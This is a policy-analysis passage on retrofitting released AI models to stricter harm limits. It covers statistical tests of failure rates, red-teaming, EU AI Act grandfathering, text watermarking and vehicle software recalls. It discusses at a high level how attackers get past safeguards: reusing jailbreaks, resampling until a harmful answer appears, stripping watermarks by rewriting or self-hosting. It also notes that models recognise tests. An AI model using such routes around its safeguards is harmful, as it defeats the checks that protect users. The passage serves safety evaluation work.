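The options are weaker once a model's weights have been downloaded. Hosting sites can remove the model, but there seems to be no good published evidence on how much this reduces its use. Companies other than the developer can also release replacement versions, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek-R1, but people who want the old ability have no reason to switch.

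Safeguards are more promising where a known business runs the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that user monitoring and classifiers may be relevant to companies that build on another company's model. If a bank adds these safeguards, they protect its customers but don't affect a criminal who runs the same model at home.

Even finding the businesses can be difficult. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models were already widely used, including at Airbnb and DoorDash, and that much of this use was hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The chairs also cite public reports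 that an attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model in attacks on South Korean banks.

According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report warns that removing these models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the chairs base those figures on the history of Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment a House committee called a threat in 2012 and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The chairs fear the same pattern with AI. For the models themselves, they say that tracing modified versions is far harder than locating equipment, and that replacing them can take months of work.

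Both timescales could be right. A company that knows which models it runs might replace one in months, while finding and replacing every modified copy across an economy could take years. But the comparison with Huawei probably overstates the cost per installation, since replacing software doesn't require work on cell towers. The chairs are also mainly concerned about Chinese influence and security rather than a model failing a stricter limit on harm, although the practical problem of removal is the same.

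Their recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The list would help companies and regulators find affected products when requirements next tighten. It would only cover businesses that complied, and someone would still have to work out which models are in products already on sale.

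## How can a developer show that the stricter limit is met?

A developer who has tightened a filter or retrained a model also has to show that the change worked. The lower the limit, the more evidence this takes. A test of 100 requests can easily reveal a failure rate of 1 in 20, but it will probably show no failures whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of requests, and a tester tries n of them independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

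(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to AI safety tests and gives the last two figures in this table.

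| Limit on failures | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

To pass reliably, a system has to fail much less often than the limit allows. A model that fails once in 2,000 requests meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A tester who plans to tolerate one failure needs about 4,700 trials. The tester has to choose the number of tolerated failures and trials before testing starts, because adding trials until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

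Kaur examined eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Passing every prompt in that suite shows only that a model's failure rate is below about 1 in 700. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, 59% of the time. These suites can show that a model meets a limit of about 1%, but not the much lower limits that a regulator might want for requests about weapons.

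### Why attackers break the rule

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that failures are independent. Public tests often violate both assumptions. When Kaur compared two public tests with 9,089 real requests, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Test writers also produce many variants of the same prompt, which tend to succeed or fail together. If 3,000 prompts come in groups of 25 variants, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they give about as much information as 880 independent prompts.

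People who try to cause failures make it much harder to show that the limit is met. They choose the requests most likely to work, which a random sample may not contain. Their successes also aren't independent, since someone who finds a jailbreak can reuse it or publish it. The failure rate can then rise suddenly without any change to the model.

An attacker can succeed just by repeating the same request, because a language model's output is partly random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always produced the most probable next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

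Making that many attempts for every request would be impractical, so Angell and colleagues make a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often and correct for the difference. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated rate for the original is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it requires access to the model's internal calculations. Each estimate covers only one wording of a request, and an innocent rephrasing can change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

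For agents, the result also depends on whether they keep their progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed each step in ten out of ten tries. From these results, the paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

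### Setting the cut-off from the limit

Instead of choosing a filter's cut-off and then testing it, a developer can calculate the cut-off from the limit. The standard method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. The developer sets aside n labelled examples that played no part in training and picks the least strict cut-off for which

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × average harm + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

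where α is the limit and B is the most harm a single case can cause. If a missed harmful request counts as 1 and a caught one as 0, this becomes

(misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next harmful request will be missed. Suppose the developer has 999 harmful examples and blocks everything that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of them. A new harmful request from the same source is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of scoring too low to be blocked.

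| Limit on the share missed | Misses allowed in 999 examples | Misses allowed in 9,999 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 499 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 9 |
| 0.01% | No cut-off qualifies | 0 |

As the limit falls, the cut-off drops to the scores of the harmful examples that look most harmless, so the filter blocks more innocent requests. With a limit of 0.1% and 999 examples, the lowest-scoring example alone sets the cut-off, so one labelling mistake could make the filter almost unusable. With a limit of 0.01%, there are too few examples for any cut-off to qualify, so the method uses the strictest setting, which may block everything.

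The minimum number of examples is about 1/α, a third of what the rule of three requires, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of examples a developer might have collected, so it may not hold for the set the developer actually has. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of diseased tissue missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

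The method also assumes that harm never rises as the filter gets stricter. This assumption could fail if blocking is itself harmful, for instance when a filter cuts off someone in a crisis. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such cases.

A change in the incoming requests is the more common problem. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, used the method to withhold unreliable answers in tasks such as question answering. When Kotte moved the cut-offs to new datasets on which the models' error rates were above the limit, 14 of 16 broke it. Kotte also gives the smallest share of answers that any such filter must withhold:

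(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

Here μ is the error rate without a filter and α is the limit on errors among the answers that remain. A model that is wrong 24% of the time must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a limit of 10%, and at least 23.2% to meet a limit of 1%. It must withhold more if the filter also removes correct answers.

Most rule-reading guards have no cut-off to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) instead describes generating many versions of a guard's instructions and keeping those that meet the limit with 90% confidence. In one test, tightening the limit on missed attacks from 30% to 10% reduced the share of harmless traffic that got through from 86% to 58% with one search procedure, but only from 88% to 84% with a simpler one. However, the simpler procedure found no acceptable instructions in 4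 of 12 settings. How much more harmless traffic a stricter limit blocks therefore depends partly on how well the developer searches. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt, and even a 10% miss rate would be far too high for weapons-related requests.

### A framework for any model

*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works with any model and lets the user set a probability limit, such as harmful answers in less than 1% of cases. The model generates several possible actions, and a safety classifier labels each one. Software discards every action whose estimated chance of being unsafe is above the limit, then picks the best of the rest. If none remain, it uses a default, such as full braking or a refusal.

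The estimate comes from safety-labelled examples called internal test data, which show how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's draft answers are harmful, and the classifier labels 2% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones as safe. The chance that an answer labelled safe is actually harmful is then

(0.1 × 0.02) ÷ (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.25%

The answer passes if the limit is 1%. If the user lowers the limit to 0.1%, the chatbot has to refuse.

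The examples used to estimate the risk also help to train the classifier, so it may do better on them than on new cases. Kim and colleagues therefore count a harmful example as a miss if a small change in the classifier's output would have led it to label the example safe. This method, which they call conservative testing, makes the estimated risk higher and the chatbot more cautious than the raw counts would.

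The framework was tested on three tasks. A production planner had to stop making products with low demand, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, and a small chatbot had to choose among 16 draft answers. At similar performance, the planner was reportedly up to 28 times safer than earlier methods, the robot up to 140 times and the chatbot up to 3 times. The robot used 10 million internal test examples and, at some settings, had a collision rate below 1 in 10,000, which none of the competing methods achieved. The planner and the chatbot stayed within their set limits.

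The chatbot gained much less, which is a reason for caution about larger language models. Its internal test data were labelled by another model rather than by people, so the guarantee covers only what that model labels as harmful. The proof also requires internal test data that closely resemble real inputs, a correct figure for how common unsafe cases are, and a large enough allowance for the classifier's errors. An attacker who sends unusual requests can make the test data unrepresentative and the figure wrong.

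More data improves the trade-off between safety and performance, but halving the allowed error multiplies the theoretical upper bound on the data needed by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of measurements the system observes. With ten measurements, the bound grows by a factor of 1,024. A user can lower the limit without retraining, although Kim and colleagues warn that performance may suffer if the new limit is far from the one used in training.

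### What else did the fix change?

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to find out what it broke. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change. The set should also cover the old safety requirements, since training a model to refuse fraud might weaken its refusals of other harmful requests. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set of unfamiliar requests, which helps catch a fix that works only on the old tests.

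A model's average score can rise even when a fix makes some of its correct answers wrong. Suppose a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly before a fix and 82 afterwards. It may have gained nine correct answers and lost seven, leaving a customer who relied on those seven worse off. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these losses negative flips. *RADE* also measures the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. Developers can then inspect those requests, but the measure misses cases where the model still answers but its answer becomes wrong.

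Software built on a model can break even when the new answers look fine to a person. In a small manual comparison of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data and that another version wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed a security test one day and failed it the next. The paper interprets this as a sign of an unannounced change by the provider, though random variation could also explain a single failure.

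Customers can protect themselves by staying on their current version until they have tested the new one. After a safety fix, this keeps the old weights in use, so the developer has to set a deadline for switching or put a stricter filter around the old version in the meantime.

### Trial running on live traffic

A developer can run a new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, and record what it would have blocked. Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers this way for a month and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three refusals, so a month of real traffic gives a much more precise figure. Such a trial also reveals delays and software bugs.

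A trial in which the new filter flags exchanges but doesn't block them provides little evidence about missed harm. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful and the filter catches 90% of those, reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged exchanges would have about a 1% chance of finding a miss. Attackers also have no reason to change their methods during the trial, because the new filter isn't stopping them yet.

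A developer can test a retrained model before release by replaying old conversations and having the model write the next answer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes doing this with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The typical forecast of how often a problem would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were wrong by a factor of about ten. A forecast of 1 in 1,500 is therefore too close to a limit of 1 in 1,000 to show that the model meets it.

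An advantage of replaying conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of traditional tests. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure problems rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and people may use a new model differently from the old one. The company still relies on hostile testing for rare, severe failures.

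### Hostile testing by experts

Hired attackers look for failures that rarely appear in ordinary traffic. One success shows that a system breaks a rule against universal jailbreaks, but a failed attack is harder to interpret. Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 attempts, because the expert learns from each attempt. 59 independent experts would all have to fail before a developer could claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 20 such experts would succeed.

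A good campaign can still provide far more evidence than a single prompt. Suppose it would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

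To estimate the 90%, a developer can have the same attackers attack a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never publish the attackers' success rate against them. Without that rate, an outsider can't tell whether an attack failed because the safeguards were strong or because the attackers were weak.

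## What does the law require of AI systems already on the market?

When lawmakers tighten a requirement, they can apply it at once to products already in use, give those products extra time, exempt them until they change, or exempt them permanently. The last three are forms of grandfathering. The EU's AI Act uses something close to each of these four approaches.

| Choice | Example in the AI Act | When the rule applies |
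|---|---|---|
| Apply at once | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026, for old and new systems |
| Give time | Marking AI output, for generators released before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Give time | General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Give time | Existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
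| Exempt until change | Other existing high-risk systems | When their design changes significantly |
| Exempt for good | Images, audio and video generated before 2 August 2026 | Never |

Most of these dates were in the original Act, but the extra time for marking comes from an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Developers of existing generators would otherwise have had to start marking their output six days later.

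The rule that applied at once is easy to meet, because a company can tell users that they are talking to a chatbot by changing the text on a screen. The European Commission (2026) confirms in its transparency guidelines that this duty applies regardless of a system's release date. The Act's outright bans, including the new one on nudification apps, also apply to existing systems. That makes sense, because a practice that lawmakers consider unacceptable is no better in an older product.

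The permanent exemption covers outputs. It is hard to see an alternative, because nobody could find and mark every AI-generated picture already in circulation. The Commission encourages people who hold old deepfakes to label them, but doesn't expect them to audit their archives. If someone generated a text on a matter of public interest before 2 August 2026 and publishes it later, it does need a label, unless an editor has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it.

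### General-purpose models released before August 2025

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks and are built into many products. Their providers, the companies that put them on the market, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could pose systemic risk. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

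A provider keeps this extra time if it retrofits the model. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company could therefore fine-tune a model it released in early 2025, release the new version in 2026 and keep the 2027 deadline. In *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), the law firm Clifford Chance finds support for this reading in the guidelines but warns that they don't settle every case. A new large pretraining run would create a new model, which must comply from its release.

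Other companies that modify the model take on a provider's duties for the modified version if the change is significant. The Commission judges this mainly by whether the added training uses more than a third of the original model's computation. Safety training usually uses far less. The ten-minute DirectRefusal run on eight chips, described earlier, took about 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations if each chip managed 400 trillion a second. For a model that took 10²⁴ calculations to train, the threshold would be about 170,000 times as high. According to Clifford Chance, earlier working documents also applied the one-third test to the original provider, but the final guidelines do not.

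One paragraph of the guidelines excuses providers of these older models from some "retraining or unlearning". Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises it by saying that neither is required "if not feasible". That could suggest a company may leave a dangerous ability in a model whenever removing it is impractical.

The paragraph itself applies only where the provider cannot undo a past action, lacks some of the information about its training data, or would need disproportionate effort to recover it. The provider has to disclose and justify each case in its copyright policy and its summary of the training content, both of which concern what went into the model. The paragraph does not mention the duties on systemic risk, which the Commission says elsewhere continue throughout the model's life.

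If a company trained a model in 2023 on web pages whose owners had objected to such use, the paragraph suggests that it need not retrain the model, as long as it explains why. If the same model also gives real help with a biological weapon, the paragraph offers little justification for leaving that risk unaddressed after August 2027. A company could still argue that the paragraph covers this risk too, because its opening words are general. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question. The answer matters less in practice because the duty is to reduce the risk, and a provider that hosts its own model can often do that with filters rather than retraining.

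The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand further safeguards, have a model recalled, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### High-risk systems that stay the same

The Act's strictest requirements for AI systems, short of a ban, apply to high-risk uses. They start on 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Providers will have to manage risks, test for accuracy and robustness, allow for human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the requirements.

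Article 111 exempts systems on the market before the relevant date, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. The July 2026 amendment clarifies that the exemption applies to a system's "type and model", so it depends on when the first unit went on sale. Later units with the same design are also exempt and need no extra certification.

A company could therefore sell a hiring tool to one customer in November 2027 and still be selling it unchanged to private employers in 2035. humanxai (2026), a small website about AI, notes that this rewards companies for releasing their products before the deadline. The incentive is probably strongest for systems that would be most expensive to make compliant.

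The idea of a unit suits machines better than software. Two identical X-ray scanners are clearly units of the same model. But an online hiring service may exist as a single copy that its developer updates every week. After a year of small updates, it could be hard to tell whether the service still has the same design as when it first went on sale.

### Does the exemption discourage safety fixes?

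One objection is that a company will avoid improving an exempt system if the improvement would end its exemption. Suppose a safety fix for a hiring tool costs €100,000 and would save the company €300,000 in complaints and lost customers. Making the whole tool comply with the Act would cost another €400,000. If the fix counts as a significant change, the company has to spend €500,000 to save €300,000, so it doesn't make the fix. If the Act applied to the tool anyway, the company would owe the €400,000 either way, and it would be worth spending €100,000 on the fix to save €300,000.

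Some evidence for this comes from pollution law. The US Clean Air Act exempted old coal-fired power stations from strict limits until their owners made major modifications. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) found that this rule reduced investment in the plants most exposed to it, but found no clear effect on emissions.

For AI systems, only changes made after the rules start can end an exemption. A company can therefore improve its hiring tool as much as it likes until 2 December 2027, and it has a reason to finish before then. After that, the risk of losing the exemption discourages changes, including the kind of retrofit that new evidence of harm might call for.

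In some markets, competition will limit the damage, because a company can't leave its product unchanged for long while rivals improve theirs. Popular systems will therefore probably lose the exemption within a few years. It will last longest for products that nobody is working on, which may also have the oldest safeguards. This is less of a problem for systems meant for public authorities, because their exemption ends in 2030 whether or not they change. An end date for private systems would have been a simple remedy.

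Another remedy would be to ignore changes that only reduce risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points to the Commission's draft guidance on a separate cybersecurity law, where the test is whether a software update brings new or greater risks than the original assessment allowed for. Under a similar test, adding a filter that only blocked more of the harmful answers would not end a system's exemption. But deciding which changes qualify would take some testing, because a stricter filter in a medical system could block advice that a doctor needs, and safety training can weaken other abilities.

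### When a retrofit counts as a significant change

The Act's original recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

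This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems. A hiring tool released in 2026 has never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no list of planned changes to compare a retrofit with. According to Schnurr, general-purpose systems also lack an assessed starting point. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and Schnurr suggested that the guidelines list which changes count as substantial modifications and which don't.

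His paper groups the changes that might count by where they occur, and it includes both unlearning and new safety thresholds. The table applies the definition to the retrofits in this report. The answers are only probable because they depend heavily on the particular system.

| Retrofit to a high-risk system | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Retraining that the first assessment planned for | No, if the results stay within the planned limits |
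| Stricter cut-off on an existing filter | Perhaps, if accuracy or fairness changes noticeably |
| New filter or runtime shield | Perhaps, if it creates new risks or changes how the system performs |
| Fine-tuning or unlearning | More likely, because the model itself behaves differently |
| Replacing the underlying model | Likely, unless the assessment planned for it |
| Using the system for a new high-risk purpose | Yes |

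Even a small adjustment can be hard to classify. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses the vendor's settings page to change how a hiring tool scores candidates and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews, although the code and training data stay the same.

If the change does count, the modified system needs a new conformity assessment. EU product guidance lets a company reuse tests and documents for the parts the change did not affect. That helps a provider whose system has already passed an assessment, but the provider of an exempt system may have little to reuse, so its first significant retrofit would cost more than later ones.

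A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's obligations. For example, a hospital that retrains a diagnostic tool because the vendor has been slow to fix it could become legally responsible for the whole system.

### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can settle some of these questions in advance. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

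Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer should describe each planned change, explain how it will develop and test the change, and assess the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. The manufacturer has to set the test criteria in advance.

A hypothetical tool that looks for strokes on brain scans might have a change plan that allows retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided that the retrained version catches at least 92% of strokes and clears at least 90% of healthy patients on a fixed set of test scans. If hospitals later require the tool to catch 95% of strokes, the manufacturer may be able to retrain it under the same plan. If they want it to find tumours as well, the manufacturer has to apply again because that is a new use. Change plans therefore suit a stricter limit on a known failure much better than a wider definition of harm.

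The AI Act has a rough equivalent. Changes that a provider planned in its first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications, and the Act applies this explicitly to systems that keep learning in use. But for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the plan. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, and a provider that makes it very broad will rarely need another.

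Updating one AI system under a good plan can still make another system perform worse. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Someone has to test the whole chain, but a plan written for a single product doesn't assign that responsibility.

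Neither approach helps much with products already in use without a plan. An FDA-regulated device needs a new submission to add a plan, and an exempt system in the EU has no initial assessment that could include one.

### Adding a watermark without changing the weights

The duty to mark AI output is an example of a transition period for a fairly cheap fix. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it. Systems released from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while those already on the market had four more months. The fine for not complying can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

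Plain text has no metadata to hold a label, as image and document files do, so developers hide a pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that its method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then draws one at random. The watermark changes only the source of that randomness, so the model's weights and probabilities stay the same.

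According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a seed, uses the seed to give each candidate token a random-looking score, and favours tokens with high scores. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether a text contains an unusually large number of high ones.

A simplified, single-round version shows why this need not distort the writing. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. The software draws two candidates from these probabilities. It then uses the key to score each word 0 or 1, picks the candidate with the higher score, and breaks ties at random.

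| Key's score for "overcast" | Key's score for "grey" | Chance of choosing "overcast" | Chance that the chosen word scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Average | | 60% | 62% |

The four combinations are equally likely, so "overcast" still appears 60% of the time on average. But the chosen word now has a score of 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key. If only one word is possible, as after "2 + 2 =", both draws produce the same word and the key has no effect. SynthID-Text runs many rounds with different scores, which makes the pattern stronger.

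A difference of 12 percentage points is obvious in a long article but can't be noticed in a single sentence. The next table shows how often unmarked text would average at least 62% by chance if every word involved a choice like this one.

| Words in the text | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|
| 25 | About 1 in 9 |
| 100 | About 1 in 95 |
| 400 | About 1 in 1.1 million |

According to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, Google had been using SynthID on text from its Gemini models since 2024, long before the deadline. Anthropic was among about 190 organisations that signed the EU's code of practice on marking in July 2026, and it promised to add watermarks to its older models over the following months. By early November, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both released before August, had text watermarks on Anthropic's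 own services and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company was still finishing the work on Amazon's service for Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

Part of the work was evidently in the software around the model. Customers who build on Sonnet 4.6 can adjust how random its output is, and text produced with unusual settings may not carry a reliable watermark. Anthropic also applies the marks worldwide because it has no durable way to limit them to Europe. In June, it similarly could not separate users by nationality.

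The watermark seems to reduce a model's ability only negligibly. Google DeepMind used it on a portion of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports the same from its internal tests and says the effect on speed is negligible.

The protection is also modest. Light editing probably leaves enough of the pattern to detect. If the key uses the previous four words, replacing every twentieth word spoils the scores of that word and the four after it, a quarter of the total, which would cut the difference in the example from 12 points to 9. A complete rewrite removes the watermark. Code and factual passages carry less of it because they allow fewer choices of wording, and a text that Claude has only proofread may carry too little to detect. The labels on image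 files are even easier to remove, since a screenshot doesn't keep them.

A detected mark indicates that Claude probably processed the text, but the author may be a person who asked for a translation. The absence of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The sampling software adds the watermark, so anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out. The Act requires marks to be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible but sets no minimum detection rate, so a developer can comply with a method that a determined user could easily defeat.

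Anthropic covered most of its older models in four months because it could add the watermark outside the weights. The same deadline would have been unrealistic if compliance had required retraining.

### US state laws and federal bills

American states have mostly required developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report incidents, which avoids much of the difficulty of applying new rules to models already on the market. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer also has to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, so California also has to decide which changes count as substantial.

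New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties sets a numerical limit on harm that a released model could suddenly exceed. They could still lead to retrofits, because a company that has to report an incident will probably want to report a fix as well.

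Three federal proposals would go further, as Transformer, a publication on AI policy, explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in ways that matter for models already in use:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which by itself does nothing about earlier ones.
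- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and would place government evaluators inside their companies.

Liability may be the most effective of these for old models, because it would give developers a reason to fix a model for as long as people used it, without waiting for a regulator to set a new limit. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and no bill had become law by early December 2026. Until one does, federal officials who want a released model changed or withdrawn have to rely on powers written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Fable 5.

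## Did safety recalls of driving systems work?

US law already has a procedure for changing cars after their release. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must recall the vehicles and fix them for free, even if the defect is in the software. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes the recall filings. The filings on Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's driverless taxis describe in detail what the companies changed, but contain much less evidence of whether the changes prevented harm.

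### How a software recall works

The manufacturer usually decides that a defect exists, often under pressure. NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation, upgrade it to a fuller engineering analysis and tell the company its tentative conclusions. It can also order a recall, but companies normally start one first. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) says the company chose to recall its cars "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

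In its recall report to NHTSA, the manufacturer states how many vehicles it is recalling, describes the defect and its risk, and explains how the problem was discovered and how it will be fixed. NHTSA checks the report for gaps. In 2026, Waymo recalled cars because they might drive into standing water. Its report lacked a description of the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing, and NHTSA told it to supply one.

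A software update sent over the air counts as a remedy, so a recalled car may never need to go to a garage. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it had no outside owners to notify about its school-bus recall. It had finished updating the cars more than three weeks before it filed the recall report.

Tesla has also filed quarterly counts of the cars that have received its remedy. A car counts as fixed once the update is installed, even if the update is ineffective. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy works, it can open a recall query, in which it demands data and runs its own tests. It may then press for another recall.

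### Tesla's extra warnings

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which helps with steering, and cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver must keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, the investigation eventually covered at least 13 fatal crashes.

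Tesla's filing locates the defect in how the system supervises drivers, saying that Autosteer's controls may not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five problems and the change Tesla made for each.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting that also switches off cruise control when the driver overrides the steering, so the car slows noticeably |
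| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns |
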